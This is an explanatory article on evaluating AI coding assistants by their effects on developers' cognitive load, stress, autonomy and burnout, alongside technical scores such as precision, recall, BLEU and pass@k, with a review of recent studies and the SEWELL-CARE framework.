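# Evaluating AI coding assistants by their effects on developers: wellbeing, autonomy and stress alongside technical scores

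## Coding assistants and the outcomes that matter to developers

An AI coding assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that helps people write, explain, test or review software. Early assistants such as GitHub Copilot mainly completed the line a programmer was typing. Many newer ones take a written request, edit several files, run the tests and produce a finished change. Researchers and vendors mostly judge these tools by technical scores, which measure only the output. These scores include precision and recall for spotting bugs, BLEU for resemblance to a reference text, and pass@k for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes its tests. Human measures cover the developer's own state, such as stress, satisfaction and mental effort.

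Most professional developers now use coding assistants. According to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells coding tools, but it surveyed more than 15,000 developers, set quotas by region and reweighted the answers to match the worldwide profession. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its survey that year. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reported that 66% of respondents who use AI use coding agents and 63% use chatbots. The JetBrains figure is the better guide to the profession because Stack Overflow's respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the site's own publicity, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns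 that they may not represent developers worldwide.

### Completion, chat and agents

Line completion tools suggest the next line or block as the developer types in the code editor, and a keypress accepts the suggestion. The developer still writes code but makes many small judgements along the way. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a study of programmers using Copilot, participants most commonly alternated between writing something new and stopping to verify a suggestion. Some accepted suggestions and put off verifying them. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of about 30% for JetBrains' completion tool, close to Copilot's 27.5% in 2022.

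With chat, the developer types a question or request into a panel beside the code, or into a browser window, and copies or applies whatever seems useful in the reply. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) noted that writing a prompt takes more high-level thought than accepting a suggestion. Chat does better than suggestions when the task needs an explanation or wide knowledge of the codebase. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) recommends choosing between the two at the start of a task, since switching back and forth interrupts the work.

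A coding agent works through many steps toward a goal by itself, while the developer directs and checks it. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), 20 students worked on programming problems in April and May 2025 with GitHub Copilot, which they already used for completion and chat, and with OpenHands, an open-source agent. With Copilot, the students spent considerable time setting up the software environment, which OpenHands largely did for them. Those who reached a correct solution spent 25.1 minutes of their own time on it with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands. Including the agent's running time, however, the OpenHands total was 27.9 minutes, about the same as with Copilot.

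That measure of effort counted only the time between the agent's last action and its next start, when the student was reading results or writing a new request. It excluded time spent watching the agent run, though developers often watch. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), participants followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts and reviewed the changes or the explanation after 75% of its responses.

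Agents have changed waiting more than any other part of the job. In the logged sessions of *SWE-chat* (2026), an agent worked for 6.3 minutes on average after a request to write code, and for 3.5 minutes after a request to understand or test it. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents small, well-defined jobs on production software that took from a few dozen seconds to a minute, but some let agents work on prototypes for 20 to 25 minutes. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company, not all of them programmers. Ten said they often watched the agent for mistakes, which tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. The waits were hard to plan around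 because a run might end "within five seconds, or like an hour".

Some developers fill the gap by running more agents. Of the 14 experienced users whom Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *ParallelPilot*, eight typically ran three sessions at once, and the group did an average of 6% of its coding without AI. All 14 came from one research organisation and were chosen because they already worked this way, so they are an extreme case of current practice.

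Screen recordings show in more detail how developers spend their time. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded ten experienced developers in March 2026 as they added features to an unfamiliar application with GitHub Copilot, and sorted every moment into one of fourteen activities. The researchers then grouped the developers by how many tests their code passed and how well they could explain it. Depending on the group, developers spent 11% to 38% of the session watching the agent and 11% to 18% writing prompts. Every group spent less than 8% reading source code. One developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, but the developer could explain nothing about it and said, "I didn't really look at any files."

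Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 agent users in August and September 2026, and 83% agreed that agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as reviewing code they had not written or tracking changes across files, as very or extremely demanding mentally. Half of the sample reported both. These answers are compatible, since a person can have less to do and find what remains harder. A survey that asked only about workload would have missed the mental demands of supervision.

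### Seven outcomes, from minutes to months

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task takes. It is high when a developer reads a change spread over a dozen files and must remember which function calls which. Flow is absorbed, uninterrupted concentration, as when a developer works on a stubborn bug for an hour without noticing the time. Both can change within minutes, and a single request from an agent for permission to run a command may end flow. One can also change without the other. The students in *Code with Me or for Me?* reported less cognitive load with the agent, but their ratings showed no clear difference in flow.

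Stress is mental or emotional strain from demands that a person feels exceed what they can handle. Someone who must approve a database command they do not understand, an hour before a release, is likely to feel stressed. Because stress depends on how a person perceives the demands, two people with the same deadline can feel different amounts of it. A hard puzzle with no deadline may cause high mental load without stress. Stress can pass in an afternoon or last for months, so a question about it has to specify a period.

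Developers' satisfaction with a tool is easily confused with their satisfaction with a task or a job. A developer may like an assistant but dislike how it has changed the job. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) measured job satisfaction. Of 18,876 respondents, 22% were happy at work, 45% were "complacent" and 33% were not happy. Layoffs and a poor hiring market, as well as AI, affect those answers, so the figures are weak evidence about the tools themselves.

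Autonomy is how much say a developer has over how and when they work and which tools they use. A developer whose manager requires an agent for every task has lost some autonomy, even if the agent is good. The questionnaire that Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2026) used for *From Gains to Strains* includes the item "Do you have any influence on how you carry out your work tasks?" The study treats autonomy as a job resource, meaning a feature of work that helps people cope. *Survey Questions*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, includes an item on how far people feel that using AI at work is mandatory. Some of the literature on agents uses the word differently. Wu and colleagues use it to mean how far a developer lets the agent work alone, which can be a great deal even when the developer has very little say over their own work.

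Burnout is a lasting state of exhaustion, cynicism about work and a reduced sense of being effective. Feng and colleagues asked respondents, among other things, how much they agreed with the statement "I feel mentally and physically exhausted from work". Burnout also includes a loss of interest, and one respondent described moving "mountains of work" with AI while losing the passion for it.

Commitment has two meanings in this field. It can mean dedication to a task, as when a developer keeps looking for the cause of a fault after a quick patch has made the tests pass. Organisational psychologists use the word to mean attachment to an employer, as when an engineer turns down a better-paid offer to stay with the team. This attachment, like burnout, grows or fades over months.

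A study's length limits which effects it can find. Sessions of 40 minutes with each tool, as in the student experiment, are long enough to measure load and flow but not burnout, which would require months of use and repeated questions. A tool that makes each task easier could still leave people worn out after half a year, for instance if their employer responds by assigning more tasks.

Wellbeing, autonomy and stress matter first to developers themselves, who live with the exhaustion or boredom after work. They also matter to employers because strained people make mistakes, fall ill and leave. In *Physical, Psychological and Occupational Consequences of Job Burnout*, Salvagioni, Melanda and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies that followed workers over time and found that burnout predicted later heart disease, depressive symptoms and absence from work.

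### Four ways to measure them

Questionnaires are the most common method, and there is almost no substitute for them in measuring satisfaction or burnout, since only the developer knows how the work feels. However, people use rating scales differently, and filling in a form interrupts work. In *Beyond Productivity*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026) gave developers at SAP a paper form to keep on their desks, partly to remind them without interrupting them. Self-reports are also a poor way to measure things that can be timed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that developers estimated AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. That result covers only early-2025 tools and concerns speed rather than feelings, but it is a good reason to keep perceived measures, which come from developers' own reports,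 separate from objective ones.

One kind of objective measure is based on behaviour. In a reaction-time test, a person does a main task and presses a button each time a tone or light comes on at irregular moments. The more attention the main task takes, the more slowly they respond and the more signals they miss. The method suits a laboratory better than an office because the signals would interrupt a developer's flow. Researchers can also time visible activity from screen recordings. Qiao and colleagues did this, but they caution that time spent looking at code does not show whether the developer understood it.

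Wearable sensors can record body signals all day without anyone having to answer questions. A wristband like the one the SAP developers wore for four days records heart rate, small variations in the time between beats, skin temperature, and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. In controlled experiments, heart and skin-conductance signals can distinguish harder mental tasks from easier ones. They are harder to interpret in an office, where a walk down the corridor, a loose strap, a warm room or an argument can change the same readings. A faster pulse may come from mental load, stress or climbing stairs. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues had to remove stretches with a lot of movement and exclude two participants from the heart analysis.

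Tool logs are the easiest of the four to collect, since the assistant already records prompts sent, suggestions accepted and agent runs interrupted. Companies track many of these numbers to follow adoption. *Programming by Chat* (2026) analyzed 11,579 logged sessions, which showed what developers did but not whether they got what they wanted. An acceptance rate of 30% could come from a contented developer with high standards or an irritated one with a bad tool. Logs are more useful alongside a questionnaire, because a researcher can then check whether days with many interrupted runs are also the days people describe as tiring.

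### NASA-TLX

The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. It is now used far beyond aviation. Respondents fill in six rating scales immediately after a task.

| Scale | What the person rates | Low end to high end |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the task required | Very low to very high |
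| Physical demand | How much bodily exertion it required | Very low to very high |
| Temporal demand | How hurried the pace felt | Very low to very high |
| Performance | How well they think they did | Perfect to failure |
| Effort | How hard they had to work for that result | Very low to very high |
| Frustration | How irritated, discouraged or stressed they felt | Very low to very high |

Each of the six scales runs from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The performance scale runs from success to failure so that a high number means a heavier workload on every scale.

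There are two ways to turn the ratings into one score. The original method asks the person to pick, from each of the 15 pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the weighting and take the plain average of the six ratings, known as the raw TLX.

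The choice between raw and weighted scores can matter a good deal for programming. Suppose a developer rates a debugging task 70 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 55 for temporal demand, 30 for performance, 60 for effort and 50 for frustration. The raw score is 270 divided by 6, or 45. If the developer then ranks mental demand first, followed by effort, temporal demand, frustration, performance and physical demand, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the weighted score is 885 divided by 15, or 59. The raw score is lower mainly because it gives a sixth of the weight to physical demand, which hardly varies when people sit at a desk. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same method. The six separate ratings are often more informative than the total, because an assistant that lowers effort and raises frustration by the same amount leaves the raw score unchanged.

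## What technical scores measure and leave out

Technical scores such as precision, recall, BLEU and pass@k are calculated by checking a tool's output against an answer key, which may be a list of known faults, a reference solution or a set of tests. Once the key exists, a script can do the checking without a developer taking part, and evaluators can easily repeat it for every new version. A NASA-TLX score, by contrast, requires a person to do a task and rate its workload.

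### Precision and recall

Precision and recall suit tools that point things out, such as a review assistant that comments on suspected faults in new code. Precision is the share of the tool's warnings that are right, and recall is the share of the real faults that the tool finds.

precision = correct warnings ÷ all warnings

recall = correct warnings ÷ all real faults

If a tool flags 20 issues in code that contains 30 real ones, and 12 of the flags are right, its precision is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6, and its recall is 12 ÷ 30, or 0.4. A developer has to open each of the eight false alarms, read the surrounding code and work out that nothing is wrong, and neither score measures that effort. Dismissing eight mistaken comments about variable names might take two minutes, while eight mistaken security warnings could take an afternoon and leave the developer uneasy about having dismissed them. Precision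 is 0.6 in both cases, and it would also be 0.6 for a tool that flagged 200 issues and raised 80 false alarms.

Evaluators often merge the two ratios into one number, the F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β at 1, the two ratios count equally and the example tool scores 0.48. With β at 2, which favours recall, it scores 0.43, and with β at 0.5, which favours precision, it scores 0.55. The evaluator chooses β, and so decides how bad a missed fault is compared with a wasted interruption. The developers whom the tool interrupts usually have no part in that decision.

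The weight given to precision and recall changes which tool looks best. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 review tools on pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) in public GitHub projects. In the month to 20 April 2026, one tool had the best precision, 75.5%, and another had the best recall, 49.9%. Ten of the 15 tools reached the top five under at least one weighting. Zhang and colleagues observe that ranking by precision alone favours tools that comment little, while ranking by recall alone favours tools that comment a lot.

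Other benchmarks report much lower figures. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), two configurations of the agent Claude Code found 23% to 29% of the known faults at a precision of 7% to 8%, so a developer would read about 13 comments for each one that matches a known fault. The paper's own tool was more precise, at 25% to 38%, but found only 12% to 20% of the faults.

Much depends on the answer key. Some benchmarks use a list of faults that experts compiled, and such lists have gaps. On one set of 50 pull requests, Zhang and colleagues found 41 concerns that at least three tools had raised and the experts had not listed. Some of the "false alarms" on such a benchmark are therefore real faults. For their own main ranking they used developers' behaviour as the key, and counted a comment as correct if the developer went on to fix the issue. That method has a different gap. More than half of the 518,000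 merged pull requests in their data showed no human activity after the tool's review, and the researchers had to leave these out because silence might mean that the review was useless or that nobody read it. A developer who has stopped reading the tool's comments altogether thus drops out of the score. (The company Martian funded the benchmark, and two of the researchers work for firms whose tools it ranks.)

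A few evaluators have tried to account for the harm done by bad comments. *CR-Bench* (2026) proposes a signal-to-noise ratio, the number of useful comments divided by the number of worthless ones. If every correct flag in the example is useful and every false alarm worthless, the ratio is 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5. The paper treats a high ratio as a sign of developer trust and warns that a low one can lead to fatigue and to developers abandoning the tool. That is plausible, but the ratio is calculated from the comments alone, so using it to judge fatigue is guesswork.

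A tool can also make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool caught only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems tested caught about a third.

Technical scores also leave out the effects on reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company in mid-2026. Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. They described a growing burden from code that colleagues had written with AI, and the fatigue and shallow reviews that can follow. A review tool with higher precision might ease that burden or barely affect it, and only a study of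 the reviewers could show which.

### BLEU

BLEU began as a score for machine translation. It measures how much a text overlaps with a reference text, first in single words, then in pairs of neighbouring words, then in longer runs. For each length *n*, p*n* is the share of the candidate's runs that also occur in the reference. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares, multiplied by a penalty if the candidate is shorter than the reference:

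BLEU = length penalty × (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(1/N)

Evaluators usually compute BLEU on runs of up to four words, but pairs are enough to show the problem with using it for code, and they keep the arithmetic short. Suppose a function should add two numbers and the reference solution is "return a + b". Counting the plus sign as a word, the reference has four words and three word pairs. Both candidates below also have four words, so the length penalty is 1 and has no effect.

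| Candidate | Single words matched | Word pairs matched | BLEU | Adds the numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return a - b | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.5 | No |
| return b + a | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 | Yes |

The wrong program scores the square root of 3/4 × 1/3, which is 0.5, and the correct one scores the square root of 1 × 0, which is 0. The wrong program does better because it keeps more of the words in their original order. The correct one loses points for putting the numbers in a different order, which makes no difference to a sum. With runs of up to four words, both programs would score zero on a line this short.

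BLEU has the same fault when used to score programs written by a model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants powered the first GitHub Copilot. For four problems, Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of the model's correct and incorrect solutions, and the two sets overlapped heavily. They concluded that a better BLEU score may not mean that more programs work.

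CodeBLEU, a later variant, gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords and compares the structure of the two programs and the way data moves through them, but it still measures resemblance. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) reports it only as a smooth signal for tracking a model's training, never for choosing between models.

### pass@k

Chen and colleagues proposed running the code instead. They wrote 164 small programming problems, called HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a solution as correct if it passed every test for its problem. This fixes the problem with BLEU, because "return b + a" passes any fair test of addition, while "return a - b" fails any test where *b* isn't zero.

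Models give different answers on different attempts, so the score allows for *k* of them. To estimate the chance that at least one passes, evaluators generate a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the *c* that pass, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random are all failures. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three pass. Then pass@1 is 0.3. For pass@5 there are 252 ways to choose five attempts out of ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so the score is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The final figure is the average over all the problems.

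A model that is right 30% of the time scores far better when it has five tries, but somebody or something must still find the attempt that works. Chen and colleagues pointed out that pass@k assumes an all-knowing judge who has the tests. Their best model solved 37.7% of the problems in a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among them, but only 44.5% when the researchers took the attempt in which the model had the most confidence. A developer without tests has to rely on the model's confidence or read the candidates. Chen and colleagues wanted a completion tool to show a single suggestion so as not to overwhelm the user, but pass@k does not account for how many candidates a person is willing to read.

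Today's papers mostly report pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, which doesn't assume that someone can pick the correct program from several. The score still depends on the quality of the tests. A program can pass while being hard to read, insecure or inconsistent with the rest of the codebase, and the problem may have been in the model's training data. According to Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real repair tasks for coding agents, went out of use in February 2026 after leading models turned out to reproduce its reference solutions word for word.

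Test results can also miss code that would help a programmer. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022), 49 experienced programmers judged how valuable pieces of generated code would be to them. They nearly always valued code that passed its tests, but they often valued failing code too if it would take little effort to fix. A score that combined test results with similarity to a reference solution matched their judgements better than either measure alone. Similarity indicates how much editing a program still needs, though it is a poor guide to whether the program works.

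### What all four scores leave out

All four scores measure a piece of output, so they are the same whoever receives it. In *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?*, Tan, Long and colleagues (2024) gave 27 computer science students programming tasks with and without one of three completion tools. The tools generally raised completion rates and saved time, but could slow down the more experienced participants. An assistant's pass@k is the same for the novice it helps and the more experienced programmer it slows down. These scores are also the same for a developer who enjoys correcting drafts and one who went into programming to write code.

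Technical scores also leave out the developer's circumstances. How useful a review comment is depends partly on whether the code's author already knew about the problem and on what else the project needs that week. A correct warning about slow code may be welcome in a quiet month and maddening an hour before a release, but it counts as correct in both cases when precision is calculated.

None of the formulas includes the time a developer spends waiting, reading and checking, or the effect of repeating this work for months. A tool with a pass@1 of 0.9 still fails one time in ten, so the developer must check everything or accept some faults. That may seem acceptable on the first day, but after six months of checking, the developer may be tired of it or may have stopped, even though pass@1 has not changed.

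Finally, the scores do not depend on who decided that the developer should use the tool. In the review example, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.4 either way. The eight false alarms are a nuisance to a developer who can switch the tool off, but they are compulsory work if the employer requires an answer to every comment before new code goes in. The developer's autonomy differs between the two cases, and perhaps their stress does too.

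Technical scores leave out the developer partly by design. This is useful for comparing two models, because the result doesn't depend on how tired a particular user was. The omission becomes a problem when a vendor or manager takes a high score as evidence that developers are better off.

### Whether better scores mean better help

Defenders of technical scores can reply that a tool which gives more correct answers must, on the whole, be more helpful to its user. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the largest early test of that claim and now mainly of historical interest, gave 243 people in the United States, four-fifths of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. It assigned each participant to work with no assistant or with one of seven models, through either completion or chat. The models ranged from Code Llama 7B, a small open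 model from Meta, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and their HumanEval scores differed widely.

Broadly, the better models helped more. Participants without an assistant took about 400 seconds per task. GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds, Code Llama 34B saved 64 and GPT-4o saved 60, while the weakest model added 10 seconds. Only the GPT-3.5 saving was statistically significant, and no model significantly raised the number of tasks people finished.

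Users' speed gains were not proportional to the differences in benchmark scores. In the chat version, Code Llama 34B scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the smaller Code Llama model, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than Code Llama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond some point a better benchmark score may bring little practical benefit. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the 95% confidence interval around the 8.3% runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster.

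The effect of assistance also depended on the type of task. Across all the models, assistance cut the time for data-handling tasks by 26.3% and for editing existing code by 17.1%, but it lengthened the time for algorithmic puzzles by 11.4%. Those puzzles came from HumanEval, so the models were scored on the problems where they helped people least.

Participants did not always prefer the model that saved them time. They accepted 5% of the completions from Code Llama 34B and 9% of those from the smaller Code Llama 7B, although only the larger model saved time. That difference in acceptance could be chance, but people also rated the larger model as less helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 against 4.2. Their comments suggest that context and speed were the reasons. More than half of those who used the larger model's completions complained that it lacked context, for example by offering code in the wrong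 programming language, and in chat it took about ten seconds to answer, compared with five for the others. HumanEval scores do not reflect this delay, which evidently affected how people felt about the tool.

The study's tasks took minutes, and its models are several generations old. It measured time, output and preference, but not stress or fatigue. It remains useful for its finding that a model's score, the user's speed and the user's opinion can change independently, even in a half-hour session.

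Newer benchmarks involve people more directly. *CentaurEval*, a 2026 benchmark, contains tasks designed to be too hard for a person or a model working alone. Models alone passed 0.67% of them, and the 45 human participants, working alone, passed 18.89%. The benchmark evaluates the pair, which is an improvement on scoring the model by itself. However, its pass rates still measure only task completion, and a pair can succeed even when the person is exhausted.

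*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) introduced the Human-Centric Composite Score, which combines ratings of how readable the code is, how closely it follows the developer's style and how easy it is to review. To test the score, the researchers built a benchmark of 1,800 realistic coding tasks, each with a developer's style profile and review annotations from a pool of 120 developers. They scored six families of models on both the new measure and pass@1.

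Pass@1 and the composite score had a correlation of 0.92 across the six families, so differences in pass@1 account for about 85% of the variation in the composite score (0.92 squared is 0.85). This supports the use of technical scores. If it holds generally, a team that chooses a model by its test results will usually get the more readable code as well, and need not pay 120 developers to find out which model writes it.

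With only six models, however, a correlation of 0.92 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.99, by the standard approximation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also an exception, with the highest composite score of the untuned models but not the highest pass@1. Training provides stronger evidence that two measures that rise together across models can still diverge when a developer works on one of them. When the researchers trained a model further on examples of code that scored well on the composite measure, its composite score rose by 16 points and its pass@1 fell by only 0.01. A team that tracked only pass@1 would have seen a slight decline.

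Despite its name, the Human-Centric Composite Score rates code. The closest it comes to the developer's experience is ease of review. Reviewers spent 28% less time on code optimised for the score, and their defect detection rate rose by 15 percentage points. Faster, more accurate reviewing is probably less frustrating, but the score does not measure frustration, so it cannot replace asking developers about stress or satisfaction.

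### Studies of people that leave out wellbeing

Most research with human participants has not filled the gap left by technical scores. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on what coding assistants do to the people who use them. It excluded automated benchmarks and studies that used people only to rate a model's output. The review first collected 27 papers that set out to measure productivity. It then added 18 that measured related outcomes, using the SPACE framework, which treats satisfaction and wellbeing as one of five dimensions of productivity.

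The reviewers counted 187 different markers across the 45 papers, where a marker is anything a study used as a sign of productivity or a related outcome, from lines of code to interview remarks. The papers explicitly about productivity used a median of five markers each and leaned towards time, output and activity in the code repository. Markers of the developer's experience formed the smallest of the four main groups. Only three papers defined wellbeing, in terms of stress, physical and mental discomfort, or fatigue, and all three relied on self-report. These markers appeared only in the second stage, when the reviewers looked beyond what the field calls productivity.

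Most of the studies were also short. Of the 45, 34 gathered their data on a single occasion and six ran for a long period, so few could have tracked a slow effect such as burnout.

A second review, *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026), seems at first to contradict this. It mapped 39 peer-reviewed studies published up to December 2024 onto the same SPACE framework and found that 30 of them (77%) covered satisfaction, more than covered any other dimension. From that figure alone, a reader would conclude that researchers had covered the human side rather well.

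The two reviews differ mainly in what they count as satisfaction. Mohamed and colleagues included any study that dealt with developer experience, self-efficacy (a person's belief that they can do a task), trust or cognitive load. Twenty-three of the 30 studies qualified through developer experience, which includes whether people found the assistant easy to use. Wittig and colleagues used narrower categories, separating satisfaction, psychological aspects and wellbeing. From a paper that examined both usefulness and trust, they kept only usefulness, because trust is an opinion about the tool and not an outcome for the developer.

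The two reviews also drew on different papers. Mohamed and colleagues included only peer-reviewed studies of productivity, some of them experiments on students. Wittig and colleagues included only work from 2023 onward, left out studies made up entirely of students, and accepted preprints and industry reports. The reviews agree closely on wellbeing: Mohamed and colleagues report that none of their 39 studies examined it, and Wittig and colleagues found only three of 45 that did. The 77% figure is accurate as the share of studies that asked people something about their experience with a tool, but it is not evidence that researchers know how those people are faring.

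Of the 39 studies in the mapping study, two followed the benchmark practice of using BLEU to measure quality, and seven used the rate at which developers accept suggestions. Thirty-five (90%) drew on self-reports such as surveys and interviews, but only 15 of the 39 used an established questionnaire or framework. None used body sensors to measure cognitive load.

This reliance on self-report appears to tilt the results. Wittig and colleagues sorted 167 results from the explicit productivity papers by direction. Of the 90 based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative. Of the 77 based on objective measures, 55% were positive and 14% negative, and the rest were mostly neutral. The gap is consistent with the mistaken belief of the open-source developers that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But the two kinds of result need not conflict, because a developer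 may feel more productive when the dull parts of a job have gone, even if the job takes as long as before.

These percentages have three limitations. Wittig and colleagues often took several results from one paper, so the 167 results are not independent, and they call their statistical comparison exploratory. The first author did most of the screening, and a second reader checked samples and doubtful cases. The tally covers only measures that papers presented as signs of productivity, and none of these measured wellbeing, so it cannot show whether self-reports of stress or fatigue follow the same pattern.

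The wording of the questions may account for some of the tilt toward positive results. Many surveys ask people how far they agree with a statement such as "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Developers whom the tool slowed down and developers it didn't affect can both only disagree, so the researcher cannot separate harm from no effect. A survey made up of such items will produce few negative results, even if many developers had bad experiences.

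## Theories of how an assistant affects the person using it

A theory of how tools affect people can help evaluators decide what to ask developers and what answers to expect when adding human measures to technical scores. Ben Sghaier, Boudrias and Sahraoui (2023) objected that technical scores overlook the person who uses the tool. In *Toward Optimal Psychological Functioning in AI-driven Software Engineering Tasks*, they proposed a framework for this purpose, called SEWELL-CARE. It links features of a task and its tool to effects on the developer, and allows these links to differ between people and workplaces.

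### The parts of SEWELL-CARE

The framework has 16 characteristics, seven contextual parameters and ten outcomes in four groups.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Characteristics of the task | Interdependence, skill variety, significance, identity, complexity, feedback, specialisation, error rate, autonomy, problem solving, accountability |
| Characteristics of the tool | Automation, explainability, quality, relevance, timeliness |
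| Context: the person | Experience, knowledge |
| Context: the workplace | Job stability, team support, team communication, software infrastructure, scope |
| Outcomes: performance | Objective performance, subjective performance |
| Outcomes: general wellbeing | Motivation, satisfaction, stress, overload |
| Outcomes: work dynamics | Task conflict, role ambiguity |
| Outcomes: attitude | Commitment, rejection |

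Error rate is the share of mistakes a task can tolerate, so a prototype would rate higher than a payment system. Significance is how much the task affects people or other work. Scope covers deadlines and whether the project is for a client or for internal use. Role ambiguity is uncertainty about one's duties. Rejection means refusing a task, openly or by avoiding it, and commitment means dedication to the task.

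To apply the framework, an evaluator describes the person and workplace by rating the contextual parameters from 1 to 5. The evaluator then picks a few characteristics and outcomes, works out whether and how strongly each characteristic raises or lowers each outcome, and adjusts the task or tool accordingly.

In their introduction, Ben Sghaier and colleagues list autonomy, stress, satisfaction and commitment as things a fair evaluation should cover. In their model, however, autonomy is an input and the other three are outcomes. An evaluator who follows the model would therefore treat autonomy as a possible cause of stress, and would not compare two tools by how much autonomy they leave the developer. This is a weakness, because tools can change autonomy. The model has no path from automation to autonomy, since both are inputs, yet Ben Sghaier and colleagues rely on such a path when they explain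 that automation might stress an experienced developer by taking away her fine-grained control.

### A novice and an expert reviewing code

That developer is Bakhta, one of two characters in the example the paper uses to illustrate the framework. She and Vinh write Python for a company with a platform for analysing financial data, and both review their colleagues' code. Bakhta has several years' experience and rates 5 for knowledge and 4 for experience. Vinh is in an entry-level job, has never reviewed code before and rates 1 for both. They have the same team support, team communication and software infrastructure.

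A code review tool could help developers to different degrees. It might only flag a possible problem, or it might also locate the problem and suggest a change, or write the review comments. Ben Sghaier and colleagues considered what happens to each developer as four characteristics of the task increase.

| When this rises | Vinh, the novice | Bakhta, the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Performance and motivation rise, stress falls, and he accepts the task more readily | Performance rises, motivation falls, and stress may rise |
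| Complexity | Performance and motivation fall, stress rises, and he tends to reject the task | Performance stays level, while motivation and stress rise |
| Significance | Performance and motivation may fall, stress may rise, and he may reject the task | Performance and motivation rise, stress falls, and she accepts the task more readily |
| Problem solving | Motivation falls, stress rises sharply, and he tends to avoid the task | Motivation rises strongly and stress rises mildly |

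More automation therefore helps Vinh in every respect, because it simplifies a job that is still too hard for him. Bakhta reviews better with it but finds the work repetitive. If the table is right, a company should let the tool write comments for Vinh and perhaps only flag problems for Bakhta, even though its precision and recall are the same for both.

The table is harder to use when a tool changes several characteristics at once, as most tools do. A tool that writes the review comments raises automation and probably lowers complexity and problem solving. The framework predicts that all three changes reduce Bakhta's motivation. Her stress, however, may rise with automation and should fall as complexity falls. The framework has no weights for combining these two effects, so it cannot predict whether she ends up more or less stressed.

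Bakhta and Vinh also differ in job stability, where Bakhta scores 4 and Vinh 2. Vinh's stress over important tasks might therefore come from inexperience or from fear of losing his job over a mistake, and the example doesn't show which.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues inferred all these links from earlier literature. They call the links correlations, a term that normally refers to figures calculated from data, but they measured nothing. Their example had no participants and used no validated questionnaire. As examples of the research behind the links, they cite a paper on the neurology of art and a book on flow, neither of which is about code review. They describe the framework as descriptive for now and hope to build predictive models later. Even the link between automation and Bakhta's performance is doubtful, because Tan and colleagues found that completion tools could slow the more experienced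 students in their study.

### Work design research

Work design research, in which psychologists study how the features of a job affect the person doing it, has the data that the code review example lacks. Five of SEWELL-CARE's characteristics (skill variety, identity, significance, autonomy and feedback) match those in a well-known work design theory from the 1970s. *The Work Design Questionnaire (WDQ)* (2006), by Frederick Morgeson and Stephen Humphrey, turned the field's ideas into a standard questionnaire. Respondents rate their jobs on five-point scales covering motivational characteristics such as autonomy, social ones such as support from colleagues, and contextual ones such as physical conditions.

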